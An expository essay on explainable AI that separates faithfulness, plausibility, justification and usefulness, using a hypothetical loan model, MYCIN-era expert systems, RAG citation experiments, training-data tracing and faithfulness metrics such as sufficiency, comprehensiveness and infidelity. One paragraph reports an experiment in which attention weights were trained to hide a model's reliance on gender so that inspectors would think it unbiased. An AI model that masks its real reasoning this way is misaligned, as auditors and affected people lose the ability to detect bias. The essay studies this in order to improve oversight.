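# Whether an explanation of an AI output must be true to the mechanism that produced it

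## Predictions and explanations are claims about different things

Many AI systems return an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a paragraph of text, with an explanation of it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to produce and judge such explanations. The field began with the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules, and revived in the 2010s as large neural networks, which nobody can read as a list of rules, came into practical use. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) considers the people who ask for explanations, from developers looking for faults to regulators who want accountability, and finds that they use the word "explanation" for different things.

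A hypothetical loan model takes four entries from an application form: the share of income spent on debt payments, the number of payments missed in the last two years, the months spent in the current job, and the postcode. It adds one point for each per cent of income spent on debt, ten for each missed payment, and twenty if the postcode is on a list of areas where earlier borrowers often defaulted. Months in the job add nothing because that entry got a weight of zero when the bank fitted the model to its old loans. The model returns "deny" at 50 points or more. An applicant, Dana, spends 35 per cent of her income on debt, has missed no payments, started her job four months ago and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 35 + 0 + 0 + 20 = 55, so the output is "deny".

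Read as a prediction, that output is a claim about Dana, namely that she would not repay. The bank lends her nothing, so it will never see whether she would have, and the evidence has to come from people with the same record who did get loans. If most of them defaulted, the prediction was right as far as anyone can tell. An explanation of the output is a claim about the model. An auditor can check it before any loan falls due, by changing the postcode on the form, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call a model's agreement with outcomes in the world "reliability" and an explanation's agreement with the model "faithfulness", and treat the two as different kinds of verdict.

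Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose that borrowers like Dana mostly defaulted, and that the bank tells her that her debts added 35 points and her postcode 20. The prediction and the explanation are both correct. If the bank instead gives her short time in her job as the reason, the prediction is still right but the explanation is wrong, since someone with Dana's debts and address and forty years in the same job would also have got "deny".

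That kind of error can be deliberate. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an experiment on attention weights, numbers inside a language model that people often take to show which words mattered. The experimenters trained a model to put very little weight on "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Someone inspecting the weights could have concluded that the model was unbiased.

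Suppose instead that the borrowers change. A developer builds new flats in Dana's postcode, and the people who move in repay their loans. The twenty points now rest on history that no longer applies, so "deny" is a mistake. The explanation of how the score reached 55 is still accurate, and probably more useful than before, because it leads an engineer to the outdated postcode entry. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an image classifier meant to tell cows from camels fails on new pictures because it ignores the animal and separates meadows from deserts. The explanation is good even though the predictions are bad. If the bank's letter again blames Dana's four months in the job, the prediction and the explanation are both false. An engineer who believed the letter would delete the job entry, which has no effect, and the system would keep refusing the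 new residents.

### Three questions in "why this output?"

When Dana asks why she got "deny", she may want to know how that output came about, why she would not repay, or why anyone should refuse her a loan because of it.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel separated the first two questions for science in general. Someone who asks why the television apparatus on the Ranger VI spacecraft failed already accepts that it failed and wants the cause. Someone who is told that a hurricane will veer into the Atlantic and asks why does not yet accept the claim and wants evidence for it. Hempel added that a good causal explanation also gives grounds for believing that the event happened.

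The sum 35 + 20 = 55 is an excellent reason to believe that the model returned "deny". To support the further claim that Dana would default, the bank needs its repayment records or other evidence that high scores go with defaults. Such an argument is a *justification*, meaning a case that the output is correct, whether or not the argument played any part in producing it. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between showing that a decision is good and showing how the system reached it.

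Even if a prediction is true and its origin is known, it doesn't settle what to do. People choose how to act on an output, as Yao notes, and that choice is distinct from the mechanism that generated the output. If a repaid loan earns a bank 10 and a default costs it 90, lending pays only when the chance of default is below 10 per cent. A public lender that also values the borrower's benefit from a repaid loan at 20 can accept any chance below 25 per cent. The bank should therefore refuse an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, and the public lender should approve the loan, although both have the same prediction from the same arithmetic. The law may also forbid both lenders to consider postcodes.

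### The basic terms

The *provenance* of Dana's output is everything it came from: her form, the old loans the bank used to fit the weights, and the computation itself. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses the word for the origin, history and transformations of data, models and processes, including who modified the data and how. The *mechanism* is only the internal computation that turns the input into the output, which here means adding the points and comparing the total with 50. Kalo and Guha (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, find that full provenance records are often too detailed and too far removed from what the user is trying to understand, and propose a software agent that works with the user to build an explanation from them.

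*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation is accurate about the model. The account "35 for debt, 20 for the postcode" is faithful, but the letter about the job is not. Faithfulness is less clear-cut for large models, because researchers have no agreed formal definition of it and, as Lyu and colleagues report, usually define it by the test they have chosen.

An explanation can also be accurate by luck. The bank might print the same sentence on every refusal: "Your debts and your postcode counted against you." This is true in Dana's case, but she would have received the same sentence even if the bank's model had ignored postcodes. The content of a *grounded explanation* depends causally on the mechanism it describes, so a different mechanism would have produced a different explanation. A program that copies out the points as the model adds them would produce grounded explanations.

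Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the distinction for language models' reports about themselves. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for such systems, only because it learned the phrase from its training data. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, likewise require both accuracy and causal dependence for introspection. Causal dependence does not guarantee accuracy either. If a bug in the bank's program prints each number beside the wrong label, the letters will vary with the mechanism and still be false.

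*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation seems convincing to people. Four months in a job would convince many people because it sounds like something a lender would worry about. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have either plausibility or faithfulness without the other. A copy of all of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking people which features they would use, then giving them their own answer as the explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

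*Usefulness* is how much an explanation improves a particular task or decision, so we can't assess it without knowing what that task or decision is. If Dana wants a loan next year, learning that debt payments of 29 per cent would have brought her score to 49 helps her. A regulator looking for discrimination by area needs to know about the twenty points for the postcode. A leaflet on paying off debt might help Dana as much as either fact, though it contains no claim about the model.

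### Forms of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. For Dana, the numbers are 35, 0, 0 and 20. For models that do more than add, researchers estimate the shares with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model to the complicated model's outputs near a single input. A *rationale* picks out part of the input as what mattered, such as two entries on Dana's form, or the words "dull" and "overlong" in a film review classed as negative.

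A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, Dana would have scored 35 and got her loan if her address had been in an unlisted postcode. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a catalogue that links types of explanation to the questions they answer, distinguishes counterfactual explanations from contrastive ones, which answer "why this output instead of that output". Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences, concludes that people generally want to know why one thing happened rather than another, but often don't say what the other thing is. Different contrasts can have different accurate answers. Dana's postcode explains why she was refused a loan when an applicant with the same debts across the river was approved, but the difference between her and an approved neighbour who owes less is her debts.

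A *self-explanation* is an account of an output written by the model that produced it. The loan model cannot write one, but a bank that gave its application forms to a language model could ask it for a decision and then for the reasons. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) stresses that the reasons come from just another run of the model, which predicts one token after the next, and argues that this run does not reveal the computation behind the earlier one.

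A *description of internal computation* sets out what happens inside the model between input and output. The loan model's scoring formula is a complete description of this kind, but researchers have only partial descriptions of large networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a vector of the network's internal activity into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful text, although the researchers found that the texts became more informative during training.

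### Shmueli's contrast between explaining and predicting

Statisticians have long used "explain" and "predict" for a different contrast, which is easy to confuse with this one. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) separates explanatory modelling, which tests a causal hypothesis, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations. Its example of explanatory modelling is a study of online shopping that tested the hypothesis that people are more willing to use a website if they find it useful and easy to use. A forecaster doesn't need such a theory and can use any variable that improves the forecast.

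The two aims can call for different models of the same data. When a fitted model f̂ forecasts an outcome Y from an input x, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Some prediction error is noise that would remain even with the correct model, perfectly estimated. Bias comes from getting the form of the model wrong, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain focus on keeping bias small, so that the model matches the theory. Those who want to predict minimise bias and estimation variance together, and Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

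Both kinds of modelling are about the world. Shmueli's explanatory question about loans would be whether living in a listed area makes people default. The question about Dana's output is whether living there made the model return "deny", and the answer is yes even if the area has no effect on anybody's ability to pay. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) illustrates the older contrast between prediction and explanation with a barometer, whose reading helps predict the weather even though the change in air pressure it registers is not the mechanism that produces the weather. A forecaster who predicts rain because the needle has dropped can still give a true explanation of her forecast by citing the needle.

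### Two positions

There are two main views of what makes a statement an explanation of an output. One is that the statement must be true to the mechanism that produced the output. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a matter of definition. They say the goal of explaining a model is to reveal what lies behind its predictions, so an unfaithful account "does not even satisfy the definition of an explanation".

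The other view judges explanations by what people can do with them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by its expected improvement to a specified decision, and they criticise researchers who pursue abstract properties such as faithfulness without asking what the explanation is for. Miller goes further at one point, suggesting that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to win someone's trust so that they act in some positive way.

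Interpretability researchers have recently shifted somewhat towards practical work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a team at Anthropic, which once aimed to understand mechanisms fully, now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Both teams have changed their view of which truths about a network are worth finding, but this does not commit them to accepting false claims about it.

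Some definitions require an explanation to be both true and useful. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a model as explainable only if someone can represent it accurately, in language the audience understands, and in a way that serves the purpose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes usefulness in its definition of faithfulness, meaning that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's outputs on similar inputs.

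The two views differ on the letter about Dana's job. Suppose that people who receive it stay longer in their jobs, and that this makes them better at repaying later loans. Both they and the bank benefit, even though the model gives no points for months in the job. Anyone who thinks an explanation must be true to the mechanism will say that the bank gave Dana good advice but did not explain the output. By the standard of use, the letter did well. It even fits the formal definition that Guo and colleagues use, in which an explanation is a function of the input features and the prediction, since months in the job is one of the features.

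## Explaining how an output arose and justifying it

If the bank's records showed that people new to their jobs often default, its letter to Dana would be a good justification of "deny" but still a false account of how the output arose. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the same distinction about human conduct in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

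Suppose an editor rejects a manuscript that is full of errors. She has noticed them and believes that journals should turn down careless work, but she is also still angry about the author's review of her own book. The errors justify the rejection, but if she acted out of anger, they don't explain it. When Davidson was writing, many philosophers held that giving a person's reason makes the action intelligible and isn't a causal claim at all. Davidson replied that this doesn't account for the word "because". The errors and the grudge both make sense of the rejection, and he argued that which of them she acted on depends on which caused it. On his view, a want, or some other attitude in favour of the action, together with a belief about the action, explains what a person did only if it caused her to do it. A loan model has no wants, but part of the argument still applies to it. Showing that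 a reason fits an output, however well, does not establish that the reason produced it.

The editor might sincerely deny the grudge. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often mistaken about what influenced their decisions. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, picked the pair they thought was the best quality, and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

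The first answers could be read as justifications, since "why did you choose that pair?" can sound like a request to defend the choice. The denials can't be read that way, because by then the interviewer was asking about a cause. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own choices may not consult any memory of how they made them, and may instead report what they judge would plausibly cause such a choice.

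### What MYCIN could answer

Expert systems could keep the record that the shoppers seem to have lacked. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, reasoned with if-then rules that its builders had drawn from medical experts. As it ran, it stored what Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, the rules the program had tried for that goal, and the condition that stopped any rule that failed.

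In one consultation, MYCIN prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program printed the rule that had triggered the question, starting with the conditions already met: the organism was rod-shaped, had a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection elsewhere, the rule gave strong evidence (0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that the organism belonged to a certain family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moved up one goal in the program's tree of goals and printed the rule that used the family to identify the organism. The command HOW moved down the tree, printing the number of another rule for the finding about oxygen, and "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor had answered for the Gram stain.

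These were grounded explanations in the strict sense, because a different rule or a different entry from the doctor would have changed what the program printed. They were also nearly useless as justifications. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was never to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put that fact in because the program could apply the rule without it. A student who asked why could get only the rule. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a similar case in which MYCIN correctly recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug for a serious infection, but its rule did not mention that the two work better in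 combination.

Some of MYCIN's true explanations of its behavior could not have justified that behavior. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had typed them in. Doctors usually have a medical reason for the order of their questions, but a student who inferred one from MYCIN's order would have been making it up.

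William Swartout's system XPLAIN provided the missing justifications by using a record of how the program it explained had been created. According to *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004), Swartout supplied medical facts and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer refined these step by step into a program that advised on the heart drug digitalis. The automatic programmer kept the tree of refinements, and XPLAIN built its explanations from that tree. A principle that XPLAIN cited to justify a piece of advice had therefore helped to produce that advice.

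Adding reasons to finished rules doesn't have the same effect. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had gone through. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he called the justifications his group had sought "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove that it is right.

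### A separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), by contrast, thought that the explanations given by MYCIN and its successors stayed too close to the program's reasoning. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) argues that existing facilities suited engineers maintaining a system far better than its users, because an explanation was little more than a trace of detailed steps. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information to support the result.

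Their prototype, REX, handled explanation as a separate problem-solving task. After an expert system reached a conclusion, a filter passed some clues about its reasoning to a separate module, which searched its own knowledge for a path connecting the data to the conclusion. Another module put that path into English. The user read this line of explanation, which could differ from the expert system's line of reasoning.

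Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the separation by comparison with human experts. Experts don't remember many of the details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that the freedom to do this may be part of why their explanations are so good. The separation also lets a designer build an explainer that substitutes an easier method when the system's own is too complicated for a user to follow.

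People do reconstruct their reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers show that a fluent reconstruction can miss the cause completely, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The same thing could happen in a program. A medical system might pick the right antibiotic because a faulty rule reads the patient's record number as a laboratory result. An explainer searching for a sound route from the symptoms to that antibiotic would find the one in the textbook. The doctor would receive a good argument for a correct prescription, and nobody would find the fault until a patient's record number led to the wrong drug.

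In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put fidelity first on their list of requirements. They wrote that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to be trusted, and that the way to ensure this is to generate the text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They ruled out text that a programmer writes in advance, because it would stay the same when the system changed.

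If a second method reaches the same conclusion by another route, it provides new evidence that the conclusion is right, which a trace of the original mechanism cannot do. Wick proposed using reconstruction in this way on rules that a system had learned from experience, since trying to justify a rule might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed. A justification can therefore be stronger for being independent of the mechanism, but an account of how the output arose loses its main source of authority if it is independent.

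An explanation can be made considerably more readable while staying true to the mechanism that produced the output. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype stored a chain of causes from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, with a complexity score for each step. A user who rated their expertise at 3 out of 10 was told that the overactive gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the prototype added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. Both versions came from the same chain of rules, but the shorter one skipped steps.

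Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, went further while keeping the connection. They objected that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's work in order to explain it. Their security adviser for software engineers filled in a second, simpler description of the problem as it reasoned. In the reasoning component, one relation linked a defence, its location, the damage it prevented, the location of that damage, and anything that would cancel the defence. The description for readers linked only the defence and the damage. Its wording and arrangement suited people, but its content still depended on what the program had concluded during that run.

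### Sources that support and sources that cause

Language models have no list of rules to print, and many systems offer citations instead. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the word "attribution" for two unrelated things. A *corroborative* source supports what the model wrote. A *contributive* source influenced the model to write it. Their framework covers both with one definition. Take a passage z from the output, a source s from some collection, and a function v(z, s) that scores the pair. The attributions are the pairs that reach a chosen cutoff α:

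A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α}

The attribution set contains supporting sources if v measures whether s implies z, and causes if v measures how much s affected the production of z.

Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose the figure came from a quiz page in the model's training data. An encyclopedia printed after the training ended supports the figure at least as well, but had no part in producing the answer. The difference between supporting an answer and causing it matters in practice when the model gets the number wrong. An engineer can detect the error with a reference work, but has to find the page that caused it to prevent a repeat. Methods that look for causes have the opposite weakness, since they sometimes flag training documents unrelated to the output's subject.

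Citations are most likely to be mistaken for causes in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Some of these systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations cannot reflect how the answer arose. Others have the model cite the documents it was given, and those citations may or may not reflect how the answer arose. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and the same correct citation in both cases.

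The experimenters tested for post-rationalisation on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They gave the model real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote a cited answer to each. They then took a cited phrase from the answer, typically a few words such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, where it had no context and supported nothing, and asked the question again. If a citation marks the passage that the model drew on, the model should not cite the altered passage for the added phrase.

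The new answer repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 per cent of runs. In those runs, the model cited the doctored passage 12 per cent of the time (116 of 936 cases) if it was a random passage, 57 per cent if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, which is more than the test can support. The 57 per cent are citations of planted phrases. They show that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, especially one on the right topic, but not what proportion of its ordinary citations arise this way. The experiment also covers a single model and, as its designers acknowledge, assumes that the planted phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Checking that assumption would require examining the model's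 internal states.

### Tracing an output to the training data

When a model answers from memory, the sources that caused the answer are somewhere in its training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, searches for them by their wording. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that also appear word for word in the training text, which contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps the long and unusual stretches, fetches documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation, all within seconds.

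A match proves that the wording was in the training data. A user can learn from it that a striking phrase did not originate with the model, or can read a claim in a context where it once appeared. A match does not prove that the document influenced the response, and the OLMoTrace paper warns readers not to treat the documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. The model might have learned the sentence from paraphrases that the search cannot find, or assembled it from common patterns without being influenced by the matching page. The page might even quote the sentence to deny it. Worledge and colleagues list exact matching as one possible choice of v. They suggest that a source which both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it could be a sign that the model had memorised the text, but OLMoTrace tests only for the match.

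To find influence, researchers ask what would have happened without a given training example. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, set out the standard comparison. Training on n examples z₁, …, zₙ chooses the parameters θ that make the average error L as small as possible. Leaving out one example z gives a second set of parameters:

θ̂ = argmin (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

θ̂₋z = argmin (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), summing over every zᵢ except z

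The influence of z on an output is the difference between what the two models return for the same input. In Dana's case, the bank would delete one old loan, refit the weights and see whether her score changed. Doing this for every example in a large training set would take far too long, so *influence functions* estimate the result by calculating how the parameters would shift if z counted slightly more.

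Missier and colleagues joined such an estimate to a record of how the data had been prepared. They trained a small network to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For a 14-year-old girl in first class, a related method ranked three other passengers as the most influential training examples. The top one was another girl, whose missing age the preparation script had replaced with the median, so the network learned partly from an age that nobody had observed. Missier and colleagues speculate that the three passengers ranked highest because they resembled the 14-year-old in age or sex, but leave the validation of influence for other work.

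Removing one example at a time can also hide a cause. If five hundred old defaults in Dana's area gave her postcode its twenty points, deleting any one of them would hardly change her score, although together they account for all twenty. Similarly, a fact like the capital of Germany probably appears in thousands of a language model's training documents. There may be no single page that determined the model's answer, and a tool that displays one makes the answer's origin look simpler than it was.

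### A correct account written without access

In the cases so far, the justification differed from the cause. Suppose now that they coincide. Command R+ writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. Imagine that it takes "Berlin" from the first document, and that the citation step then picks the same document only because the word appears in it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This citation meets all three conditions. Yet the model would have cited the same document if it had already known the answer, and it might have cited another passage if "Berlin" had been planted there. The citation is faithful but not grounded, so it meets the definition but could fail the test that goes with it.

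People give accounts like this all the time. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a stranger walking up to a man and hitting him. If someone later asks the man whether he likes the stranger, he'll say no, because the stranger hit him, and he'll be right about the reason. But an onlooker could have given the same reason, because being hit is an obvious cause of dislike, so they don't count the man's accuracy as evidence that he has observed his own mental processes. He and the shoppers may have used the same method, which works when the real cause is one that anybody would think of.

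Davidson's condition suggests that an accidentally correct account does explain the output. The grudge explains the editor's rejection if it caused the rejection, regardless of how anyone came to know about it. A colleague who guesses at the grudge from a general belief that editors are vindictive has named the true explanation, but has no evidence about this editor.

That lack matters more when people rely on many such accounts. Suppose the bank hires a consultant who knows a good deal about lending but has never seen the scoring formula, and who correctly names the factors behind a refusal in 90 letters out of 100. Dana's letter is one of the 90, but she can't tell that from reading it. The consultant is usually right because the bank fitted its model to old loans and the consultant learned from borrowers of the same kind. A language model's account of its own output could be right in much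 the same way. But this agreement depends on the borrowers being alike, and it will fail wherever the bank's model has picked up something peculiar to its own data. The ten wrong letters will therefore tend to concern the refusals an auditor most needs to find, which are those based on a factor no lender would think of, just as no shopper thought of position.

The auditor could still use the consultant's letter as a suggestion about what to check. The evidence that the letter was right about Dana's postcode would then come from rerunning the model with a different postcode, and the rerun would provide the same evidence without the letter.

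## What faithfulness requires and how it is tested

The auditor who reruns Dana's application with a different postcode is testing an explanation for faithfulness. The test is easy because the loan model has four entries and a formula that anyone can read. For a neural network that processes whole documents, researchers first have to decide what counts as an accurate account of the model, and then what to measure.

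Much current usage follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* separate plausibility from faithfulness, meaning accuracy about the reasoning process behind a prediction. They trace this sense of "faithful" to a 1985 paper and list other names for much the same property, including fidelity, accountability and descriptive accuracy. They complain that researchers often showed only that an explanation looked sensible and let readers assume that it described the model. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there, because it has legal consequences.

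Several rules follow from distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. People's opinions of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge. Testers shouldn't use the correct answers to the model's task, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. A model that its designers call "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other.

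Without an answer key, researchers can still test an explanation method by building a model whose reasons they know in advance. Lyu and colleagues describe one way to do this with film reviews. The labels "positive" and "negative" are reassigned at random, then every article is changed to "the" in reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Any model that then predicts the labels better than chance must be using the articles, because nothing else in the text is related to the labels. An explanation method that highlights "wonderful" has therefore failed. Passing the test proves less, since a method that works on a model built this way may not work on an ordinary one.

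For ordinary models, Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions. The first is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is doubtful, since different computations can give the same answers. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it gives them similar outputs. Lyu and colleagues challenge this with the example of two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model might recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so the two faithful explanations would differ. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that remove part of the input and check how the output changes are based on this assumption.

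Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to treat the faithfulness of an explanation method as a yes-or-no question. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so critics can nearly always find an input where it misdescribes the model. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful a method is, so that researchers could say when it was faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs.

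### Three tests and a disagreement

Suppose a model reads film reviews and returns a score s, from 0 to 1, for the class "negative". One review contains the words "dull", "boring" and "refund". Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for these words, with 1 if the word is present and 0 if someone has removed it. The model computes

s = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃

The review scores 0.6 for containing "dull", "boring" or both, and another 0.4 for containing "refund", so with all three words it scores 1.

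Two of the best-known tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Both tests apply to a rationale R, which here is a set of words:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the model's original output score. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the rationale lowers that output score.

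The rationale {"dull"} scores 0.6 on its own, so its sufficiency is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Without it the review still scores 1, because "boring" is there, so its comprehensiveness is 0. The rationale {"refund"} scores 0.4 on its own, so its sufficiency is 0.6. Without it the review scores 0.6, so its comprehensiveness is 0.4. "Dull" is therefore a better rationale than "refund" by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness.

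Both measurements are correct. "Dull" can produce most of the score, yet it makes no difference in this review because "boring" can substitute for it. "Refund" produces less of the score but has no substitute. "Dull" and "boring" don't contribute independently, as words are assumed to, and this affects the two tests differently.

The same kind of reversal occurs with real models. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by several methods, removed or kept the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and averaged the results. In five of their seven datasets, scores based on gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes) did slightly better than attention weights on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency, so the choice between the two methods would have depended on the test. DeYoung and colleagues described the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

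They measured plausibility separately, by comparing the words each method chose with the passages people had marked. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), but a tester who relied on human agreement would have picked attention weights.

*Infidelity* is a test for the numbers in a feature attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the numbers φ as a forecast. If a tester subtracts some change I from the input, the attribution implies that the score will fall by the sum of each φᵢ times the change in that feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast over a chosen distribution of changes:

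infidelity(φ) = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that every forecast was exact. The result depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one word at a time from the film review, the score falls by 0 for "dull", 0 for "boring" and 0.4 for "refund". The attribution (0, 0, 0.4) then has an infidelity of 0, while (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which splits the shared 0.6 between the first two words, has an infidelity of 0.06. If the tester instead removes all three words together, the score falls by 1. The split attribution then has an infidelity of 0, and (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0.36. But (1, 0, 0), which assigns all the credit to "dull", also has an infidelity of 0.

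Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular explanation methods are each the best possible by this measure for some choice of changes. The plain gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are best for removing groups of features with a particular weighting. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that some methods trivially pass a test of whether attributions add up to the total change in the output, because they guarantee this by design.

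### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each put a different explanation first. They then propose a common form for such tests, which they call the faithfulness functional. For an explanation e of the output at input x,

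Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The rule ℓ uses the model's scores to assign a number to each pair of inputs, with higher numbers counting in the explanation's favour. The operation A combines these numbers into one, usually by taking the mean. For comprehensiveness, ν contains a single altered input (the review with the rationale removed), ℓ is the drop in the score, and there is nothing to average. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of changes, ℓ is minus the squared error of the forecast, and A is the mean.

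A test fits this form only if the tester chooses the comparisons without querying the model further and the assessment uses only the model's scores at the original and comparison inputs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They sort the eight into three families.

| Family | Test | Altered input | Result that favours the explanation | Combination |
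|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Input after a chosen change | Actual drop close to the forecast | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random group of features set to a baseline | Bigger drops where the attributions add up to more | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced step by step | Score falls early | Mean |
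| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score moves up or down | Mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
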